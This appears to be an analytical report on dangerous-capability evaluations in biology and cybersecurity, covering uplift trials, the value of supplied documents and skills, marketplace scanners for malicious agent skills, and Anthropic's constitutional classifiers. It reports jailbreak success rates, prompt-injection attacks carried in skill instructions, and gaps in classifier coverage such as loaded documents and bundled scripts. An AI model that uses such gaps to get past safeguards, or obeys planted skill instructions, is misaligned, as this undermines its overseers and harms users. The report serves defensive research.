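The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On the unpublished laboratory protocols, no model reached 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

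OpenAI argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do. The rival models came close on most tests even without browsing, which strengthens that argument. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the most those rivals could do by testing them without it.

Browsing helped in biology but rarely in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. In hacking exercises, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. The researchers had blocked sites with solutions to the exercises, so the most helpful pages were unavailable.

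### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also limited what gpt-oss learned about biology by filtering out hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets to about half their usual share of the training data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which performed similarly on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology once both models had been given the same training to remove refusals, but the two scored about the same.

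This shows that halving the data had little effect on the final scores, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless in general. Half of a large biology collection is still a lot of material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the topics they tested. Browsing may also have hidden a difference, because a model that can search the web relies less on memory. Running both models with and without the browser would have shown whether o4-mini could answer more from memory. Wallace and colleagues say that training gpt-oss further on the filtered documents might still raise its scores.

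### Hints that go beyond a realistic library

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests came closer to a controlled comparison. In five simulated networks, models received the goal alone, the goal with a rough plan for reaching it, or the goal with part of the code for a solution.

No model succeeded when given only the goal. The two accounts disagree about the results when models were given the rough plan. According to the OpenAI model card, no model solved any of the networks with that plan, but Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints".

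Most attackers could not get a plan written by someone who knows the solution. If a model fails even with such a plan, ordinary reference documents are unlikely to help it succeed, so this arm can provide stronger evidence of inability than a realistic library would. The reasons for failure also matter. The gpt-oss models often wasted time on slow commands, used tools incorrectly or ignored parts of the hints. A better harness might fix some of these problems even if more documents would not.

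### What developers supplied in 2026

By 2026, developers routinely gave models some outside material in dangerous capability tests, but usually not the same test with and without it. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5.1 are typical. They gave the model different amounts of help:

| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch for the flaw | Full exploit in 222 of 410 runs |
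| Firefox 147 | Crashes found by an earlier Claude model | Full exploit in 245 of 250 runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | A starting point for testing each program, with no clues about its flaws | At least a crash in 78.7% of runs, and the top score on 17 targets |

The OSS-Fuzz test used about 830 starting points, so the model got the top score on only a small share of them. Its success rate was much higher in the Firefox test, but the crashes supplied there may not account for the whole difference, because the programs were different and the Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defenses. Running the Firefox test without the crashes would show how much they helped.

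OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. The test supplies a patch, which reveals a good deal about the flaw, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model would have found the flaw without the patch.

ExploitBench included one matched comparison of prompts. In half of the runs, the harness sent Mythos 5.1 a message to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit. It reached an average of 12.61 out of 16 milestones in those runs, compared with 11.80 in the others. The message contained no information about the flaw, so this small gain came from persistence.

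Anthropic's clearest comparison of different resources was in biology. Adeno-associated viruses don't cause disease, and gene therapies use them to deliver DNA. The model had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. It either relied on reasoning alone or was given one of four resources: an existing protein model called ESM-2, or one of three collections of protein sequences for training its own model. Each of the five setups was limited to 24 hours and two million tokens, with no internet access.

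Using reasoning alone, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple application of ESM-2. With a general protein collection, it scored highest of the models tested. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 with the two collections that included data on adeno-associated viruses. Those data came from a different type of the virus and could mislead a model that relied on them too heavily. Because material on the right subject can still be misleading, there is good reason to test more than one collection.

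Another biology task tested whether models could learn from earlier work. The models had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. In one condition, they also received eight graded reports from attempts by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in this condition, but it also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, so the reports may account for only part of the improvement. A test with the same extra time and tokens but no reports would have isolated the effect of the reports.

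Anthropic also had experts probe the model by hand, generally with web search and research tools available. It reports that better harnesses and prompts partly corrected some of the model's scientific weaknesses, but gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained. That is useful evidence about elicitation, but it doesn't show what a skill written to fill those gaps would do. Anthropic mentions no skill packages in its accounts of the biology and hacking tests.

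OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in conversations with plug-ins connected to see whether it would act safely on sensitive or harmful requests. This test measures the model's willingness to carry out such requests. A developer could use many of the same plug-ins in a capability test, with the model's refusals removed, to see whether the plug-ins let it complete tasks it fails without them.

### Skills that nobody has written yet

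A test can include only material that exists or that the evaluators create. Suppose n equally qualified experts each write a skill for the same task, and after the model's release m more do the same. If no two skills are equally good, the probability that the best one comes from the later group is

m / (n + m)

If evaluators test five skills before release and 95 more are written afterwards, the formula gives a 95% chance that a later skill beats all five. It doesn't measure how much better that skill would be. The advantage might be tiny if the first five already covered everything useful. Evaluators can roughly gauge the likely advantage from the spread of scores among the skills they have. If five experts' skills produce scores between 50% and 53%, another author's skill is less likely to make a large difference than if the scores range from 20% to 70%.

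Later authors may still know a trick that all five experts missed, so evaluators would need to repeat the test as new material appears.

### The cost and danger of writing good material

Few people know a dangerous field well enough to write a good skill for it, and their time is expensive. For the test of unpublished laboratory protocols, OpenAI collected more than 100 protocols and kept 52, then recruited 12 more experts to set the human benchmark. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Their data still left out many skills, including exploiting unknown flaws in real software.

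Developers could share some of this work with outside specialists. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests for advanced biological threats and to expand the tests that people carry out. The specialists who write such tests could also write or choose the reference material. A cheaper option is to have a model condense existing documents into a skill and ask an expert only to correct it.

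For the most serious threats, a good skill would itself be dangerous. Someone who stole it could load it into any capable agent, and it might work even better with later models. Wallace and colleagues faced a related problem with their fine-tuned models, and withheld the weights and published only a general description of the training. A skill would be harder to contain because it could be only a few pages long.

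Evaluators can reduce this risk by having experts write skills only for harmless stand-in tasks, and using documents that are already public for the dangerous task. They can then estimate what an expert's skill would add. In the cheesemaking example, the skill eliminated about 30% of the failures that remained with the textbooks:

(0.52 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.30

If the same model scored 20% on a dangerous task with public documents, a skill of similar value would raise the score to about 44% (0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80). This estimate is rough because it assumes that expert instructions help equally with both tasks. Gains in SkillsBench ranged from slightly below zero to more than 90 points, so evaluators would need several stand-ins and should pay particular attention to the largest gain.

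## How much of the uplift comes from the model and how much from the documents

When an agent succeeds only after someone loads the right documents, the model's developer and the documents' author can each credit the other's work. Both have a point, because how much the model or the documents add depends on what the user already has.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

Suppose researchers ask people with no training to repair an antique clock. One group works alone, one has repair manuals, one has a language model, and one has both. The success rates are invented:

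| | Without manuals | With manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 20% |
| With the model | 25% | 55% |

The model adds 15 percentage points for people without manuals and 35 for people with them. The manuals add 10 points for people without the model and 30 for people with it. Together they add 45 points, which is 20 more than their separate gains of 10 and 15. This extra is called the interaction:

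55 − 20 − 25 + 10 = 20

It could arise because the model explains passages that a beginner would misread, while the manuals supply measurements that the model doesn't know.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release the model should count 35 points if every library already has the manuals. Someone deciding whether to publish the manuals should count 30 if everyone already has the model. These figures add up to more than the total gain of 45 because both include the 20-point interaction between the model and the manuals. If both instead measured from a person working alone, their figures would total only 25, because both would omit the interaction.

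The size of the interaction also depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied. The manuals double the success rate and the model multiplies it by 2.5, so if the effects simply multiplied, the rate with both would be 50%, only slightly below the actual 55%. A trial should therefore report the success rate in every group, since a single ratio or difference can hide how the model and the manuals interact.

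### Dividing the joint gain

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint gain by averaging over the orders in which the parts could be added. Here there are only two orders, manuals first or model first:

- manuals: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (55 − 25) = 20 points
- model: ½ × (25 − 10) + ½ × (55 − 20) = 25 points

The shares add up to 45, so none of the gain is missing or counted twice. With two parts, each part's share is the gain it produces alone plus half the interaction.

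The 20 extra points appear only when the manuals and the model are both present. The Shapley value splits them equally by convention, and nothing in the results shows that half is the right share. The Shapley value is useful for summarizing a system with many parts, but it is a poor guide to what a restriction would achieve. Withholding the model from people who have the manuals would lower their success rate by 35 points, rather than the 25 that the Shapley value assigns to the model.

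The interaction can also be negative. If a manual and a model supply the same missing fact, a person who has one gains little from the other.

### Whether people could just read the documents

People often object to counting any of this gain against the model because users could read the documents themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but that the same information is already on the internet.

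A person with access to the documents still has to find the right one, understand it, adapt it to the situation and carry out the steps. If a beginner with the manuals had a two-thirds chance of getting through each of these four stages, the overall success rate would be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. If the model raised the chance at each stage to 86%, the overall rate would be about 55%. Moderate help at every stage could therefore produce the large gain in the clock example, even if every manual were free.

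Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website can't help a reader who gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar process. A capable model can point the reader to reliable information and respond to problems as they come up.

Agents weaken the objection further because they can carry out instructions that their users don't understand. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* contrasts earlier work, in which GPT-4 gave people step-by-step instructions for using protein design tools, with newer agents that can run some design workflows themselves. A user of such an agent may not need to read the documents.

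The objection is more convincing for physical work, because an agent can run a program described in a manual but can't turn a screw in the clock without a robot. It is also more convincing when the user is an expert who would have found and understood the documents anyway.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the additional risk that a technology creates compared with what people could already do. They developed their framework for open-weight models, but it also works for add-ons. For a public skill that teaches agents to find software flaws, the six steps would be:

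1. Identify the threat, including who would use the skill and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the existing risk, since attackers already have scanning tools, public lists of flaws and other models.
3. List the existing defenses, such as software updates and rewards for reporting flaws.
4. Look for evidence that the skill adds to the risk despite those defenses.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps by using the same skill on their own software.
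6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In two cases they worked through themselves, they judged the marginal risk from open models low for automated detection of software flaws, where attackers and defenders already had similar tools, but considerable for fake sexual images, because a model fine-tuned on a particular person lets someone with no photo-editing skill make them. The low rating dates from early 2024, and agents have become far better at finding software flaws since then.

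The fourth step can use more than one baseline. A developer might compare an open-weight release with no release, or with offering the same model only through a website. For an add-on, the equivalent baselines are the model without it and the model with the best similar material already available.

When the baseline moves with the technology, small gains can add up unnoticed. If ten successive releases each raise the success rate by three points over the one before, each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, even though the total gain is 30 points. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline as well, such as a person with the internet and no model, would show the cumulative gain.

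### Early trials of attack planning

Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps by giving some participants a model and others only ordinary resources. In early 2024, the research organization RAND and OpenAI each published a trial on planning a biological attack. RAND compared plans from 36 people, some with only the internet and others with one of two language models as well, and found no significant difference. In OpenAI's trial of 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

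Anthropic's later trials with stronger models found gains. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than the control group. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

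To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Protocols | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
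| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But even the best protocol contained two critical errors, so none would have worked as written. The agent working alone did about as well as the biologists using the same model. This comparison is rough because there were only five agent runs, but it suggests that these biologists, who were not weapons specialists, added little to what the model could do with its tools.

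Specialist knowledge may also matter less once people have a strong model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one expert in using language models planned how to protect rice from an engineered disease, with every pair using Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist did better than all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the pairs with specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The exercise tested what specialists added, but it could not measure how much the model helped because no pair worked without one.

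Expertise still helped in other tests. In a trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but says that users with more expertise benefited more from the model. When it tested Mythos 5.1, it found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for relying on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and for not having outsiders check its conclusions.

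### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The researchers, mainly from Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, used eight sets of computer-based tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. The control group could search the internet but could not use language models or Google's AI summaries. The other participants had internet search and several language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

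The trial was only partly randomized. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The researchers randomly assigned each of the other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, to one condition.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The gain varied widely between tasks:

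| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Programming task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology, with a key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two tests, novices with models also beat experts with only the internet, who scored 22.2% and 31.0%. But models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. An agent working on its own may therefore be more capable than a trial of novices using chatbots suggests.

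Of all the tasks in these trials, the long-form virology task came closest to supplying reference material. Both groups received the published paper describing the task's method, and access to the models made no measurable difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper meant participants had to read information rather than search for it. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding the right information, and a good document could provide part of that value.

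That would support the objection that people can read the documents themselves, but the evidence is weak. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so its effect is unknown. The researchers also accidentally left out a required section of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

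The control group had search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The instructions stated only the goals, so both groups had to find their own protocols and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Models may have helped people grow cells. 68.8% of those with models succeeded at this, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). People with models also got further on average and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

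So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these users and models.

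In the trial, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

The participants used chatbots from mid-2025, without skill files or specialized tools. Hong and colleagues warn that the result is not an estimate of the worst case or of what a model could do with additional software. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial, argues that novices are the wrong people to study and expects experts to reach dangerous levels of capability first.

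A rise in success also doesn't raise risk by the same amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker would still need a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

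### The missing comparison

None of these trials varied the documents separately from the model. In every trial with a control group, both groups could use the internet, so both already had a vast collection of documents. In the clock example, this is like comparing the 20% group with the 55% group and leaving out the other two. The trials can estimate what a model adds for someone who already has public documents, but they can't show how much the documents contributed to that gain or what an expert's skill would add.

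Cost is one reason to leave groups out. A trial with the success rates in the clock example would need fewer than 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the model's 35-point gain among people with manuals. Detecting the 20-point interaction would take

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.1875 + 0.2475) / 0.20² ≈ 134

people in each of four groups, or more than 500 in total. The four numbers added together are p(1 − p) for each group's success rate p. Active Site's trial, the largest of its kind, had 153 participants.

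A smaller trial could still answer the most important question for add-ons, which is how much a skill helps people who already have the model and the internet. Everyone would have both, and half would also get a skill written by an expert. If 25% succeeded without the skill and 55% with it, about 40 people per group would be enough. The trial would not separate the model's contribution from the skill's, but it would show how much tests of the model with ordinary internet access underestimate what its users could do later.

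### Who is responsible

Responsibility for misuse depends on what each party knew, intended and could have prevented, as well as on how much each contributed, so even a perfect division of the uplift would not settle who is responsible. Someone who writes an ordinary clock manual may contribute a large share of a burglar's success at opening a clockwork safe without having done anything wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues observe that people usually hold developers of closed models to the standards they expect of a product. For open-weight models, there are no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user. They recommend that developers state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to the companies that build on their models. Developers could similarly state which kinds of add-on skills and tools their tests covered, so that a company adding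 others would know it had to test them itself.

Each party also has different means of preventing harm. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and cut off a customer, but a developer that has published the weights can't do either when someone runs their own copy. A skill's author can leave out a dangerous step, but rarely knows who will install the skill. The user usually knows the purpose best, but may not understand everything the agent does to achieve it.

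The closest precedent for skill marketplaces in the work of Kapoor and colleagues is their discussion of fake sexual images. They consider it impractical to stop general image models from spreading, because those models run on ordinary phones and laptops. They do consider it feasible and justified to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to making such images, which would require developers to coordinate with sites such as CivitAI, where people share customized models. A skill marketplace could treat skills built for fraud the same way. This would work less well for a skill that finds software flaws because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, looking for flaws is not in itself misuse.

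## Screening uploaded files, retrieved passages and skill files

Marketplaces that want to stop distributing skills built for fraud rely largely on automated screens to find them, as do model providers that want to know when a customer has loaded dangerous biology papers. What a screen can detect depends on where it operates.

### Six places for a screen

| Where the screen acts | Who controls it | What it can see | What it misses |
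|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The marketplace | The whole package, including scripts | Skills that people share elsewhere, and what users do with a skill |
| Installation | The user or an employer | The package and the computer it will run on | Anything the person installing it chooses to ignore |
| Loading into the context | The model provider or whoever runs the harness | The document together with the request | Scripts that run without entering the context |
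| The model's own judgment | The developer, through training | Everything in the context | Harmful work that looks routine |
| Output | The model provider | The answer | Answers that look harmless on their own |
| Actions | Whoever runs the harness | Commands, file changes and network traffic | Advice that a person carries out by hand |

A marketplace can inspect a skill at publication, before anyone uses it. ClawHub runs its full set of scans on thousands of publication events a day, according to IT Brief UK. But Yang and colleagues found no scanner at skills.rest or at SkillsMP, the largest of the marketplaces. Content can also change after review, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

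An employer can allow only approved skills on its computers. That protects staff from malicious skills, but a check at installation does little to stop someone who deliberately installs a harmful skill on their own machine.

Once a document is in the context, a screen can compare it with the user's request. The model can do the same, but in tests by Jiang and colleagues, models were more willing to help when the context contained a harmful skill. Users can add rules to an instruction file, but these usually work only if the model follows them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in CLAUDE.md files with the agent's built-in controls and found that only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control.

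A check on actions can block a command regardless of the model's output, and it can do so with little delay. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measured a median delay of 67.6 milliseconds per tool call on a laptop. Setting the right limits is harder. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested three classifiers that predict which permissions a task needs. The paper's preferred classifier granted too few permissions on 21% of tasks, and those tasks would have failed if the harness had enforced the classifier's decisions.

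### Attack scanners and misuse screens

Most marketplace scanners look for malicious skills. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, also focuses mainly on these. A misuse screen instead looks for dangerous knowledge or purposes, regardless of who would be harmed.

A skill can therefore pass an attack scanner and still make a system more dangerous, as an accurate guide to a hazardous laboratory procedure might. A clean scan can reassure the person installing the skill, but it doesn't give an evaluator a reason to leave the skill out of a capability test.

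When a detector blocked a skill because its content conflicted with a model's safety policies, Yang and colleagues counted the block as a false alarm unless the skill also attacked its user. Blocks of this kind made up 90 of the 2,790 findings they analyzed. Some of the blocked skills contained guidance that could facilitate abuse, which a misuse screen might be right to block.

Marketplaces can screen skills for unacceptable uses as well as for malware. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe a browser automation skill that ClawHub labeled malicious because it openly promoted getting past websites' bot detection. The person installing it was not necessarily the victim. They argue that a marketplace can reasonably refuse to distribute such a skill even when malware scanners find nothing.

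### How well detectors find malicious skills

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built *MalSkillBench* to test how well scanners detect a wide range of attacks in skills. It contains 3,944 malicious skills, including 703 that attackers had published and 3,214 that the researchers generated. They ran each generated skill with a coding agent in an isolated environment and kept it only if there was evidence that the attack worked or that the agent had recognized and refused it. For comparison, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they assumed to be harmless.

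The malicious skills carry the attack in code, in written instructions to the agent, or in both. The table shows the share of each kind that four detectors caught.

| Detector | Code | Instructions | Both | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules and language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
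| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |

Sentry's detector caught 98.4% of all the malicious skills. The abstract gives that figure for code attacks alone and says the detector performs much worse on instructions, but the detailed results show a large drop only for the other detectors. Sentry's weakness was that it falsely flagged almost a quarter of the popular skills.

Detector rankings depend heavily on which skills a test includes. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the full set but 87.9% of the skills that attackers had published. Two accounts had published 81% of those, and most delivered malware of a kind that VirusTotal recognizes. A test on published skills alone would have made VirusTotal look like one of the best detectors.

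Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. The best overall, skill-vetter running on the model Qwen3.6, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, but no marketplace uses it. The best detector that a marketplace uses missed 4.9% of the malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

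Detectors that used a language model often found the attack but failed to block it. In 64.3% to 90.4% of misses, depending on the detector, the detector rated the finding as too minor or dismissed it on review. With a revised prompt, skill-vetter running on GPT-5.4 missed fewer attacks, and its average number of false alarms on 150 harmless skills fell from 66 to about 9.

Verdicts can also change between scans. Across three identical runs on one set of skills, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64.3% of the skills. A skill that fails one scan might therefore pass the next without any changes.

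Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose skill-vetter scanned the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues downloaded, and 0.3% of them, or about 255, were malicious:

- malicious skills caught: 0.93 × 255 ≈ 237
- harmless skills flagged: 0.063 × 84,875 ≈ 5,347

Only about one in 24 flagged skills would be malicious. The true proportion might be higher, because the test sets included harmless skills that looked especially suspicious. But a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would still remove many useful ones, and having people review thousands of skills is expensive.

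Running a skill can help settle doubtful cases. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested suspicious skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what an agent does. Nearly all confirmed attacks involved tools that run commands, write files, install skills or start new processes. They tested only skills that both a language model and an outside scanner had flagged, so the sandbox could not catch attacks that either one had missed. The agents also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that may have failed to carry out some attacks.

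For misuse, a sandbox is less informative. It can record a stolen password, but not whether a laboratory protocol would work.

### Why ClawHub's scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills from May 31, 2026. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. A static scanner searches the code and text for risky patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the powers it gives an agent. ClawHub then has a language model, almost always GPT-5.5, weigh the scanners' results with other evidence and label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

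| Scanner | All skills flagged | "Suspicious" skills flagged | "Malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static scanner | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Only 468 skills, or 0.69%, set off all three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills set off just one. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills. If their results had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on about

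5,225 × 32,856 / 67,453 ≈ 2,545

The overlap was therefore only about 29% more than chance would produce.

Koc and colleagues report that no two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags many more skills than the others. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the two would have agreed on only 16%.

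Much of the disagreement comes from the scanners' different purposes. VirusTotal finds known malware in bundled files. SkillSpector finds skills with broad powers or poor disclosure, many of which are legitimate. One skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files received SkillSpector's highest risk score and a clean verdict. ClawHub shows SkillSpector's findings as advisories that do not automatically block a skill, according to OpenClaw.

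These results don't show which scanner was right. The verdicts come from a language model, and 24.3% of the "malicious" ones had no support from any of the three scanners. Koc and colleagues plan to have people check a sample. A bigger problem for a safety case is that even perfect agreement among these scanners would be little evidence of what a skill teaches an agent.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

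Model providers have built the best-documented misuse screens. Anthropic introduced its own in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a set of written rules that would, for example, allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial harmful and harmless conversations, then trains classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked the model's inputs and another checked its outputs.

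A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. *Exstill* (2026), a review of how companies screen their models' traffic, reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

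The next version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes anyway. For each token t, the probe gives a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·ψₜ + b)

ψₜ is the list of internal values at that token, training sets w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the request and answer together. The final score is 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, before conversion to a probability.

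Only about 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They had people search for ways to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

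| Design | Cost relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

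Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and reports an 87% drop in refusals. That drop is relative to the original system's refusal rate of 0.38%. The updated version of the old design in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the probe.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If these occur independently, the chance of finding one or none is

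e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

Nobody found an attack on the new system that worked on all eight questions. The system may well be more robust, but the count alone is weak evidence of that.

### Whether the classifiers cover loaded documents

Both stages of the new system should respond to uploaded papers, retrieved passages and the text of SKILL.md files. The second classifier reads the answer in the context of the input, and the probe uses internal values that depend on everything the model has read. This is an advantage over a screen that reads only the output, because an answer such as "use the second method at the lower temperature" may look harmless without the document it refers to.

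The main results don't show how well this works in practice, because they don't separate text that a user typed from text that came from a file or a search. The analysis of the probe also cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about how the probe handles longer documents. A useful test would place the same dangerous passage in a typed message, an uploaded file, a retrieved document and a skill file, and compare how often the system catches it in each.

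Bundled scripts are a further gap. When one runs on the user's computer, the provider's classifier may see only the command and the result.

The classifiers also cover a narrow range of subjects. Anthropic trained the version it deployed in May 2025 on conversations related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not aim to block single, widely available facts. A skill for finding software flaws would fall outside that training, so a provider would need another screen for it.

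### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also screens in stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology and, if so, passes it to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm instead. Screening by topic is less likely to miss a dangerous biology request that looks innocent, but it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

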